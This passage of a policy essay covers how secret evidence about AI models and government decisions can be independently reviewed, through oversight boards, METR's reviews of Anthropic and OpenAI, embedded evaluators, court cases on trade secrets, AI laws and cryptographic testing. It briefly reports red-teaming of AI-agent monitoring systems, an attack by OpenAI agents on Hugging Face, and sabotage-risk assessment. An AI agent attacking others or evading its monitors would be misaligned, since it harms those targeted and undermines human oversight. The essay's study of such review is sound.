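The experts who disagreed about Fouchier's bird flu paper had to decide what to keep secret. Cleared reviewers can also check whether a decision based on secret material was right. This job differs from a special advocate's. Suppose a reviewer of the invented regulator's refusal finds that the staff tested build 14 by mistake, but that the version meant for release gives even more dangerous answers. The reviewer should report both findings, while a special advocate would raise only the first because the second would hurt the developer.

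The public has more reason to trust the reviewer, who doesn't represent either side. The developer may prefer the advocate, who has to keep looking for weaknesses in the test after a neutral scientist would have stopped. But reviewers can be scientists, and they don't have to wait for someone to sue. Three official bodies in the United States and Canada have done this kind of review for years, sometimes despite resistance from the agencies they review.

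### A nuclear safety board that can't give orders

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to check the safety of the sites where the US Department of Energy builds and dismantles nuclear weapons and handles the waste. It has up to five members, who must be experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board can see classified information, post inspectors at the sites, and subpoena witnesses and documents.

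The board sends its recommendations to the energy secretary and publishes them without the classified parts, but it can't close a building or fine anyone. The secretary normally has 45 days to publicly accept or reject a recommendation, and accepting one requires a plan for carrying it out. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, its recommendation goes to the president.

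This worked fairly well at Hanford, in Washington State, where the department was building a plant to turn radioactive waste into glass. Outsiders could follow the whole dispute over the project's safety culture without learning anything about nuclear weapons. An engineer, Walter Tamosaitis, told the board he had lost his role on the project after raising safety concerns. The board investigated and in June 2011 published its conclusion that the project had a flawed safety culture. The secretary accepted the board's recommendation but disputed some of its findings. The following January, the department's own safety office reported that a significant number of staff were reluctant to raise concerns.

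The department has also tried to limit what the board sees. In May 2018 it issued an order that narrowed the board's access to information, staff and sites, and the board objected publicly. The original law should already have prevented this dispute, but settling it took until December 2019, when Congress amended the law to require prompt, unrestricted access.

A board like this could recommend that the hypothetical regulator repeat its test on the version meant for release. Publishing that recommendation would reveal nothing dangerous. The regulator could refuse, but it would have to do so publicly within weeks, and the developer would learn what was wrong with the test.

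### A privacy board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews US counterterrorism programmes. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007. It has five members, and no more than three can be from the same party. It can read any executive agency's records, including classified ones, and interview officials. It has to ask the Attorney General to subpoena evidence from people outside the executive branch. It must publish its reports as far as classification allows, but agencies don't have to follow its advice.

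Its best-known success concerned the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. Officials had defended the programme with secret examples of its usefulness, much as Gonzales had defended warrantless surveillance. The board examined these examples and reported in January 2014 that it had found no threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Three members also concluded that the programme lacked legal authority and should end. The other two disagreed and published their reasons. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

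Citizens couldn't have checked the secret examples themselves, so the board stood in for them here. The board also partly answers Sagar's objection that overseers work in secret too, because the public could read the finding and the dissents.

But the board can do little without a quorum of three members. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three members chosen by Democrats, and because one seat was already vacant, only one member remained. A federal judge ruled in May that he had removed two of them unlawfully, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold in July. The law that created the board didn't specify when a president may remove a member. The board had also lacked a quorum from early 2017 until October 2018, because members left and nobody replaced them. A government that dislikes a reviewer may therefore be able to hinder it by removing members or leaving seats empty, without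 denying it any documents.

### Canada's right to see almost everything

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, founded in 2019, can review national security work in any federal department. Before then, separate bodies watched the main intelligence agencies, and none could easily follow a case from one agency to another. The review agency has a legal right to any information a department holds, including legal advice but not cabinet confidences. It publishes an annual report and redacted versions of its reviews. Its recommendations aren't binding, but if it thinks an agency may have broken the law, it must tell the responsible minister, who must inform the Attorney General.

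One early review covered the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals-intelligence agency. The agency hides Canadians' names in its reports, but other departments can request the names if they have a good reason. The reviewers read the requests and found that 28% lacked sufficient justification, although the agency had approved 99% of the requests. Only someone with access to the files could have found that officials were barely enforcing the requirement.

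In their first annual reports, the reviewers also complained that the same agency was slow to answer requests and didn't let them search its systems directly. A reviewer who has to ask for each document depends on the agency under review to find everything relevant. If the invented regulator's staff had filed the note about build 14 under an unexpected name, a reviewer who could only send requests might never see it.

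Unlike the two American boards, the Canadian body also investigates individual complaints, for example from people who have lost a security clearance. It can summon witnesses but can only recommend a remedy. The complainant can make arguments but has no right to hear the government's. None of the three bodies can reverse a decision, so an affected party would still need a court or a minister to act on their findings.

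### What METR saw, and what it could publish

Most outside review of AI developers is based on contracts rather than statutes. Anthropic writes reports on the risks of its own models, and the nonprofit tester METR has reviewed several of them. For the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. METR also had the unredacted version of a later report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and METR (2026) judged those redactions by four criteria. Such reviews at least give readers a second opinion on redacted passages they can't check themselves.

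According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers of Anthropic's February report saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic on an important point, because it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

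METR has had less control over other publications. In September it tested Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and drafted a summary for the document that Anthropic publishes with each model. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR signed off. METR could have refused to sign off, but readers can't tell how the draft differed from the final version.

In the most ambitious review so far, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied data on training and computing power, looked at results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. Its main conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3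 times.

Private access let METR include the unreleased models in its benchmark estimate, which raised the figure from the 1.7 Anthropic had previously published to 1.9. Anthropic employees had also estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed isn't the same as a company's.

The public can check very little of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

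Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing and remove the same passages.

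### Evaluators with desks inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, usually in the developer's own offices. Outsiders who test a model over the internet can learn what it does, but not how the company supervises the copies it uses internally. METR tried this method at Anthropic in March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

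METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar pilot from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting its live safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes.

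In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators continuing access and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The first team, which Anthropic announced on October 15, consists of six METR employees with company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic worries that design details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

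CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise publicly. METR's team has similar publication rights and the deepest access. The arrangement therefore restricts evaluators most on biology, where the invented developer would most need an independent opinion. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

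The embedded team doesn't appear to have published a report yet. The November assessment was a separate project that began earlier, so it can't show how well the new arrangement works. That month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that work with the evaluators had begun, and made them the subject of one of five proposed principles for AI legislation.

### Four levels of disclosure

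*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and elsewhere, distinguishes four levels of public disclosure. At each level, the evaluators would give the developer their full findings in private.

| Level | What outsiders learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | US government reviews of new models can stay at this level |
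| Statement | Who reviewed which developer, when and for what purpose | What remains if a developer uses a right to block the findings |
| Summary | The main findings, recommendations, access and limitations | The OpenAI monitoring pilot |
| Detailed report | The methods, evidence and reasoning as well | METR and Redwood's investigation of OpenAI agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face |

A statement can do harm if people think it means the developer passed. A summary avoids this, but readers can't tell whether the evidence supports it. The paper therefore recommends detailed reports at least every three months, and a published response from the developer explaining which recommendations it will follow. This resembles the nuclear board's procedure, except that no law would require the developer to respond. On this schedule, the team at Anthropic would publish its first report by about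 January 2027.

Limits on redaction are important because a detailed report can still leave out the evidence that matters most, as the November assessment did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposal would let evaluators publish without Anthropic's editorial control and would forbid the company to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the October terms also let METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

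These limits would probably have protected METR's November conclusions but not most of its evidence. Amodei's list of permitted redactions includes commercially sensitive information, which covers almost anything about how a company trains its models faster than its rivals. Anthropic could have removed the same passages as commercially sensitive without breaking the rule against hiding bad news.

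METR's right to criticise redactions is a better safeguard, because a company that abuses its power to redact risks public criticism from a respected reviewer. It would work better if the company had to give a category for each redaction. Readers could then distinguish a report with three redactions for security from one with thirty for commercial advantage. The evaluator could also mark which conclusions depend on each redacted passage, as METR did to some extent in November.

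### Government institutes as reviewers

A private reviewer usually can't see classified intelligence about what a hostile state or terrorist group can already do. The British and American AI institutes can, so they are better placed to judge whether a model's answer would help such an attacker. They can also publish their findings, as they did in November and December 2024 with joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

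Both institutes are less independent, since they belong to government departments and have depended largely on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models. The American one, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Kessler and Anthropic each cited CAISI to support their opposing accounts of that order. A body like the nuclear board could have published a short statement on which account was right, but CAISI no longer publishes its assessments and has not done so.

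Britain's institute had no part in the June order and could have given a second opinion, but it depends on American companies and officials for access to the models, and sometimes gets only a few days with them. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access, from asking a model questions to examining and retraining its internal workings. They suggest that the deepest level may be appropriate when a decision about releasing a model depends on the test. Refusals and recalls are such decisions, so a reviewer who has only a few days and can only ask the model questions shouldn't confirm them.

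### Who chooses the reviewer?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and CNA reports that this has worried experts. Money may be a smaller problem than it seems. METR tested Opus 5.5 without payment and announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it probably doesn't need fees from developers. But it needs their permission to review them. A reviewer that embarrasses a developer may not be invited back, and one hoping to be invited may soften its criticism.

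*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes several safeguards for independence. Evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest, rotate between reviews, wait before taking a job with a developer they had assessed or one of its rivals, and never accept payment that depends on the result. These rules address the incentives of individual evaluators, but a developer could still choose the most lenient organisation. Even a legal duty to have a review may not solve this. The paper cites an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but a company that hires its own auditor can usually switch to another.

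It would be safer if someone other than the reviewed body appointed the reviewer for a fixed term and had to publish reasons for ending the appointment early, even when the reviewed body is a government agency. The privacy board's members were independent of the intelligence agencies they reviewed, but not of the president, who could remove them. Neither the invented regulator nor the developer should choose the scientists who check the regulator's test.

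Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months may also start to see things the company's way. One remedy in the paper is for colleagues outside the company to review the evaluators' findings periodically. This may be difficult at Anthropic, because Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The restriction protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also excludes some of the people most likely to notice that the team has become too sympathetic. One or two METR staff with no other connection to Anthropic could be given access to review the team's findings.

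### Too few experts

Very few people do this work. One evaluator carried out the March pilot, two carried out the OpenAI pilot, and METR took part in both. When METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they planned two days on site and needed six. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

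A shortage like this makes the safeguards for independence harder to use. Rotation requires replacements, and a ban on working for rivals afterwards makes recruitment harder. The shortage also means that one organisation's mistakes or assumptions can affect what the public believes about several companies. Pozen's point about variety applies here, since five reviewers who trained together and share the same view of AI risk may add less than two with different training and views.

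More reviewers also mean more people who could leak hazard information. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Working on site reduces this risk. In the OpenAI pilot, researchers used the company's devices, which never left the building.

Another way to enlarge the pool is to show each expert less. In the invented case, a biologist could regrade a random sample of the answers in a secure room without learning which model produced them or how anyone had got past its safeguards. A statistician could check the scoring from the numbers alone. Many more people could safely do these jobs than could safely see the whole file. A few reviewers would still need to see everything, because a mistake such as testing the wrong version may appear only when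 someone compares two parts of the file.

### Nobody on the developer's side

The evaluators at Anthropic can help the public judge the company's claims about its models, but they can't tell Anthropic or its customers whether the June order was sound, because the evidence for that is in government files. AI developers now have reviewers inside their offices, but the officials who restrict their models have no reviewers with similar access and freedom to publish.

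Even if someone did, the reviewer would have no obligation to the developer. A body that chooses its own subjects may spend the year on a different decision, or conclude that the regulator's tests are reliable in general without noticing that one of them went wrong. The Canadian complaints procedure is a useful model because it requires the reviewers to deal with a particular person's case and hear that person's arguments.

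A reviewer of the invented regulator could have two duties to the developer. The first would be to answer a list of written questions, such as whether the regulator tested the right version and whether more than one person graded each answer. The reviewer could reply yes, no, or that any reply would reveal hazard information. The second duty would be to ask the developer for facts that might explain the result, which special advocates can hardly do once they have seen the file.

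If the regulator objects that such questions give secrets away, the reviewer can often prevent this by wording them carefully. Suppose the test took place on March 12 and the date is secret. Asking about that day would reveal it. If the reviewer instead asked for the filter records for the whole first half of the year, the developer would learn almost nothing, and the reviewer would still find the three hours when the filters were down.

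## What if the evidence is a company's trade secret?

Suppose the invented regulator scores its test with software bought from a private testing firm, which sells the same software to other governments and won't let anyone see how it turns answers into marks. A reviewer who wants to check the test can't get the scoring method from the regulator, because the regulator has never had it. The software may contain nothing that would help an attacker, but the developer knows as little about it as if the state had classified it.

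The firm would call its software a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Courts have often accepted this as a reason to withhold evidence, though it is much weaker than danger to the public.

### Who loses if the secret gets out

A leak of the scoring software is less serious than a leak of a method for making a virus more dangerous, after which strangers may die. The firm loses business to its competitors, but a court can estimate that loss and order whoever leaked the software to pay. The firm also chose to sell its product to a body that uses it against other people, and it can charge more if the contract requires it to accept scrutiny.

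The danger also depends much more on who reads the secret when it is a trade secret than when it is hazard information. Any capable reader can misuse the virus method, but usually only a competitor can profit from the software, so the developer's expert can read the software fairly safely as long as she doesn't pass it on or use it for a rival product.

Companies often claim that a passage is both a trade secret and hazard information, and sometimes they are right, as with the settings of a safety filter. But a company has a reason to add a weak safety claim to a commercial one, because a judge who would readily show software to an expert may hesitate after hearing that lives are at stake. A reviewer can test the safety claim by asking whether publishing the passage would leave anyone outside the company worse off. If it wouldn't, the passage isn't hazard information.

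Forced disclosure could reduce what regulators learn in the future, because developers give governments much of their access to unreleased models voluntarily and would probably share less with a regulator that had let their secrets leak. This risk justifies limiting who sees the secrets, but it is a poor reason to withhold them from everyone.

### A prison sentence and a secret score

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. It rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed consecutive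 terms of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years to be served in prison.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated it as a trade secret and didn't reveal how the program weighed each factor. Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether his score was accurate. His expert testified that the judge didn't know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides disagreed about how the program used his sex, and neither could prove its account because of the secrecy.

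The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge, could check its 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him, and could use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. But they limited how judges may use COMPAS. A score can't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must also carry written warnings, including that the company has kept the weighting secret and that nobody had yet validated the program for Wisconsin's population.

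Checking the answers would catch a wrong arrest count, but not a formula that gave arrests too much weight. The warnings don't solve this problem, because a judge who learns that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know how far to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the program worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the program's history and accuracy, but the court had refused it.

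### Teachers who couldn't check their ratings

A federal judge in Houston took a very different view the next year. From 2011 to 2015, the city's school district rated many of its teachers with software from the company SAS. The software compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its margin of statistical error. A teacher who scored below −2 got the lowest of five ratings. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

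SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers. According to *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), the district didn't audit the scores and admitted that teachers couldn't reproduce their own. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them either, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher would. The district also wouldn't promptly correct a score it knew was wrong. Doing so would have meant paying for a new analysis of every teacher, which could have changed everyone else's score.

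Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. An appeals court held that describing the laboratory's methods wasn't enough and that the controllers had a right to run their own tests. Smith thought the teachers had an even better argument, because chemists agree on how to detect cocaine, while researchers disagree about how to measure good teaching.

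The district objected that the constitution doesn't let teachers put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith replied that those secrets didn't entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. He wrote that if a public body makes high-stakes decisions with an algorithm that people can't challenge fairly, the right remedy is to drop the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

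Smith's ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial, and he dismissed the teachers' three other kinds of claim. The parties then settled. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, published by the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to fire teachers over these scores as long as the teachers can't independently test or challenge them. The union's local president said this ended the practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

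### One factor among many

The two courts differed mainly over how much the secret score had mattered. Loomis's judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Houston district also called its score just one factor that a hearing officer might or might not consider, but Smith didn't believe that. The district had set a target for removing low scorers and had made low scores an official reason for not renewing a contract.

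This resembles the British rule that a hearing is unfair if the case rests solely or decisively on closed material. But the decision-maker is usually the one who says how much the secret evidence counted. The hypothetical regulator could write that it also considered the developer's safety record and the opinions of two advisers, and that the score merely confirmed its view. To test that claim, a court could ask whether the regulator has ever approved a model with a similar score. In Houston, the court could answer the equivalent question from the published targets. Loomis had much less to go on, although his liberty was at stake rather than his job.

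### Wexler's case against the privilege

American law often gives the owner of a trade secret a privilege, the right to withhold evidence that a court would otherwise make them produce. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, the law professor Wexler argues that this privilege should not exist in criminal cases. Under this proposal, judges could still limit who sees the secret and how they use it, as they do with a witness's medical records, but the owner could not withhold it from the defence entirely.

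Part of her argument is historical. Pamela Samuelson explains in a 2017 Jotwell review that courts at first recognised no trade secret privilege, because they put finding the truth ahead of a witness's secrets. Two legal authorities, Learned Hand and John Wigmore, later disagreed about adding one to civil cases, and Wigmore, who supported it, eventually prevailed. No state had one for criminal cases until 1991, when California changed its evidence law to keep secrets from the public, not from defendants.

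Samuelson reports that an appeal court first used the California privilege to block a defendant in 2015. Prosecutors had evidence from a forensic program against Martell Chubbs, who faced a possible death sentence, and his lawyer asked for the program's source code. The trial judge ordered disclosure, but the appeal court reversed the order because the defence hadn't met the high standard for showing that it needed the code. That standard is hard to meet because a lawyer who has never seen the code can't point to an error in it, just as the developer can't answer a secret test.

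A trade secret privilege makes more sense in civil cases than in criminal ones, because the two sides in a civil case are often competitors and disclosure could help one take the other's business. A criminal defendant is unlikely to compete with a forensic software company. Wexler also points out that criminal defendants have fewer ways to get evidence before trial than parties to civil cases, so the same privilege leaves them with less evidence.

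Supporters of the privilege reply that companies won't invest in accurate forensic tools if they must reveal how the tools work. Wexler thinks that limited disclosure to defence experts wouldn't destroy a tool's commercial value, and that governments could pay for new tools through grants or prizes.

Her article also notes that the court in *Loomis* was, oddly, reassured because the judge had seen no more of the program than the defendant had. This was fair in that neither side had an advantage, but it meant nobody in the courtroom could have found a mistake in the formula.

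Her argument applies only partly to AI. The hypothetical developer doesn't face prison, and it may compete with the company whose secret it wants. If it complains that the regulator treated a rival's model more leniently, the best evidence is the rival's test file, which could reveal how the rival built its model.

### Letting a few people in

English courts handle such disputes with a confidentiality ring, a named group of people who may read the secret documents. American courts issue protective orders that do much the same. In the invented case, the testing firm would mark its scoring software as confidential, and the developer would propose who should read it, perhaps two outside lawyers and a statistician. The firm could object, for example because the statistician also advises a competitor. Each person the judge approved would promise in writing to use the software only for the case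 and to return or destroy any copies afterwards, and breaking that promise could be contempt of court.

Software usually gets extra protection. American judges in patent cases often let experts read an opponent's code only on a computer without an internet connection, in a locked room, and limit how many pages the experts can print. They may also bar the experts from helping write patents in the same field for a year or two.

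A confidentiality ring can include the developer's own lawyers and experts, who take instructions from the developer and owe it their loyalty, unlike a special advocate. They still can't tell the developer's engineers what the secret documents contain, but they can ask the engineers broad questions without anyone's permission.

Confidentiality rings may also have tiers. The outer tier might include two of the developer's employees, while only outside lawyers and experts can read the most sensitive files. In a 2020 patent case between the phone maker OnePlus and Mitsubishi, the English Court of Appeal said it would be exceptionally rare for a party's own staff to see none of the documents that matter at trial. A client has to understand the case well enough to decide whether to settle.

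Judges can stop companies from claiming too much secrecy. IPWatchdog's *Defending Trade Secrets with Protective Orders* (2020) describes a court that rejected a heavily redacted brief. The court let the company redact the actual trade secrets but required it to file the rest publicly. The court also said that the parties' agreement couldn't justify an order the court should not otherwise make.

These arrangements are less suitable for the model's dangerous answers. The threat of contempt works well on a lawyer with a career to lose, and money can repair much of the damage if a trade secret leaks. Neither would help much once a dangerous method had leaked to someone who wanted to use it. A judge could therefore put the testing firm's software in a confidentiality ring but allow only a security-cleared scientist to see the model's answers.

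### A ten-euro phone contract

European data protection law has an official, rather than the company, weigh the trade secret against the person's right to an explanation. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes how an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, but the firm claimed that its method was a trade secret, and the dispute over what it had to disclose to her reached the EU's highest court.

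In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. Neither a complicated formula nor a list of every step would do that. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

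It would have helped Loomis to learn how his score would change with six arrests instead of twelve. Such an answer also reveals less to a competitor than the code does. Someone who asked enough of these questions might still work out the formula, so the company might reasonably limit how many a person can ask.

If a company thinks that even this explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that a country can't settle this balance in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally excluding access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

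The customer still depends on someone else to read the secret for her, and a data protection office may lack the staff to judge a statistical model. The right also belongs only to individuals and covers only decisions based on their personal data, so a company such as the invented developer couldn't use it against a regulator.

### Redaction in three AI laws

Three newer laws deal directly with secrets about AI models, and they differ in who first decides what to hide.

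| Law | Who withholds | Permitted grounds | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Officials and others who apply the Act | Trade secrets and source code, inspections, public and national security, legal proceedings, classified information | The authorities, which hold the material; EU courts, if the Commission refuses a request for documents |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | The state attorney general, who can sue |
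| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Largely the same as California's after amendments in 2026 | State officials, including a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Article 78, which has applied since August 2, 2025, requires people who receive a company's information to keep it confidential. It does not entitle the company to withhold the information from them. Officials may ask only for data strictly necessary to assess the risk or use their powers. They must protect it against cyberattack and delete it when they no longer need it. The article makes an exception for cases in the EU's trade secrets law, which protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. A member of the public can also ask the Commission for a document. The Commission can withhold it to protect commercial interests, unless a stronger public interest favours disclosure,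 and the applicant can challenge the refusal in court.

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. The developer decides which redactions are necessary, but it must describe the character of each one and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Developers may not redact information just because it is bad news for them, so the law already contains something like the limit Amodei proposed.

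But SB 53 doesn't require anyone to compare the redacted version with the original. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but first needs a reason to suspect that a redaction was dishonest. An employee who has read the original could provide that reason, and the law protects some employees who report violations. The report by Bommasani and colleagues, requested by California's governor, recommended combining published information with independent checks. The state could come closer to that if the attorney general examined a few randomly chosen originals each year.

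Even the unredacted text might not settle much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from other dangerous industries, and the median score was 18%. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had kept them, and a company has little need to redact a promise to act "as appropriate".

New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 had a stronger check than California's. Developers could redact the public copy of their safety protocol, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could request a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. The state has since rewritten the act, largely on California's model.

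### Testing a model without seeing it

All these arrangements rely on somebody who reads the secret and keeps quiet about it. Computer scientists have developed ways to check some facts without such a reader. One is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip whose contents even the owner of the machine isn't supposed to be able to read. The invented regulator, which wants to hide its questions, and the developer, which wants to hide its model, could use one as follows:

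1. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test and agree on what it may reveal, for example only the number of failed questions.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Each side checks the signature. The regulator then sends its questions in encrypted form, and the developer sends its model.
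4. The program runs the test inside the enclave. It releases the number of failures, with fingerprints of the model and the questions.

The developer would see that the fingerprint belonged to build 14 and not to the version it meant to release. It would have to send its safety filters with the model, since otherwise the result would not apply to the product it planned to sell. The program would also have to grade the answers itself, because a human grader would need to read them. It may grade them less well than a good biologist would.

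OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this approach in a pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. They ran an evaluation inside an enclave on Nvidia chips so that the owners of the model and the questions did not have to show each other their secrets. The pilot showed that the procedure can work, but it used GPT-2, a small and long outdated model, and a public set of biology questions in place of real secrets. A frontier model would need many chips working together, which is harder to secure.

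Enclaves also depend on the security of the chip. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract keys from enclaves on recent Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with those keys can forge the signatures that others rely on. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so such a test should probably run in a building that neither the developer nor the regulator controls.

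### A proof with small numbers

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it relies on mathematics rather than trust in a chip. For example, a regulator might ask a model three questions and want to prove that it failed two of them without revealing which two.

It marks each failure as 1 and each pass as 0, and picks a random secret number for each question. It then multiplies 2 to the power of the mark by 3 to the power of the secret number, and publishes only the remainder after dividing the result by 23.

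| Question | Mark (secret) | Random number (secret) | Calculation | Published remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 × 27 = 54 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 × 243 = 243 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 × 9 = 18 | 18 |

The regulator now announces that the model failed two questions and that its random numbers add up to 10. The developer multiplies the published remainders, 8 × 13 × 18 = 1,872, and divides by 23, which leaves a remainder of 9. It then calculates 2<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>10</sup> = 236,196, which also leaves 9 when divided by 23. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the matching remainders show that the announced total fits the sealed marks.

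The published numbers don't reveal the marks. The 8 for question 1 could equally have come from a pass with the random number 10, since 3<sup>10</sup> also leaves 8. With such small numbers, a dishonest regulator could use the same fact to change a mark afterwards. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because nobody knows a practical way to find the second explanation at that size. The regulator would also have to prove that every mark is a 0 or a 1, which zero-knowledge proofs can also do, so that it couldn't record one failure as five.

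This example proves that the regulator added up its marks correctly. Proving that a particular model produced the answers takes far more work, because the proof has to cover every calculation the model makes. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported a system called zkLLM that could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, separate proofs for the regulator's 4,000 answers would take about six weeks on one machine, and the strongest models are much larger. A regulator could instead prove a random sample of the answers.

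### The right sum for the wrong test

In the Houston case, Smith distinguished between whether a score was accurate and whether it measured good teaching, and the distinction applies equally to these proofs. He called a score accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly, with the right data and working software. The teachers had much more success challenging the scores' accuracy than challenging whether they measured good teaching, because the constitution lets governments use imprecise methods as long as they are not irrational.

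An enclave could similarly confirm that build 14 failed 12 of 40 questions. The proof would be just as valid if the grader's occasional mistakes had produced all 12 failures, if every question came from a textbook, or if skill at answering the questions were unrelated to making a weapon.

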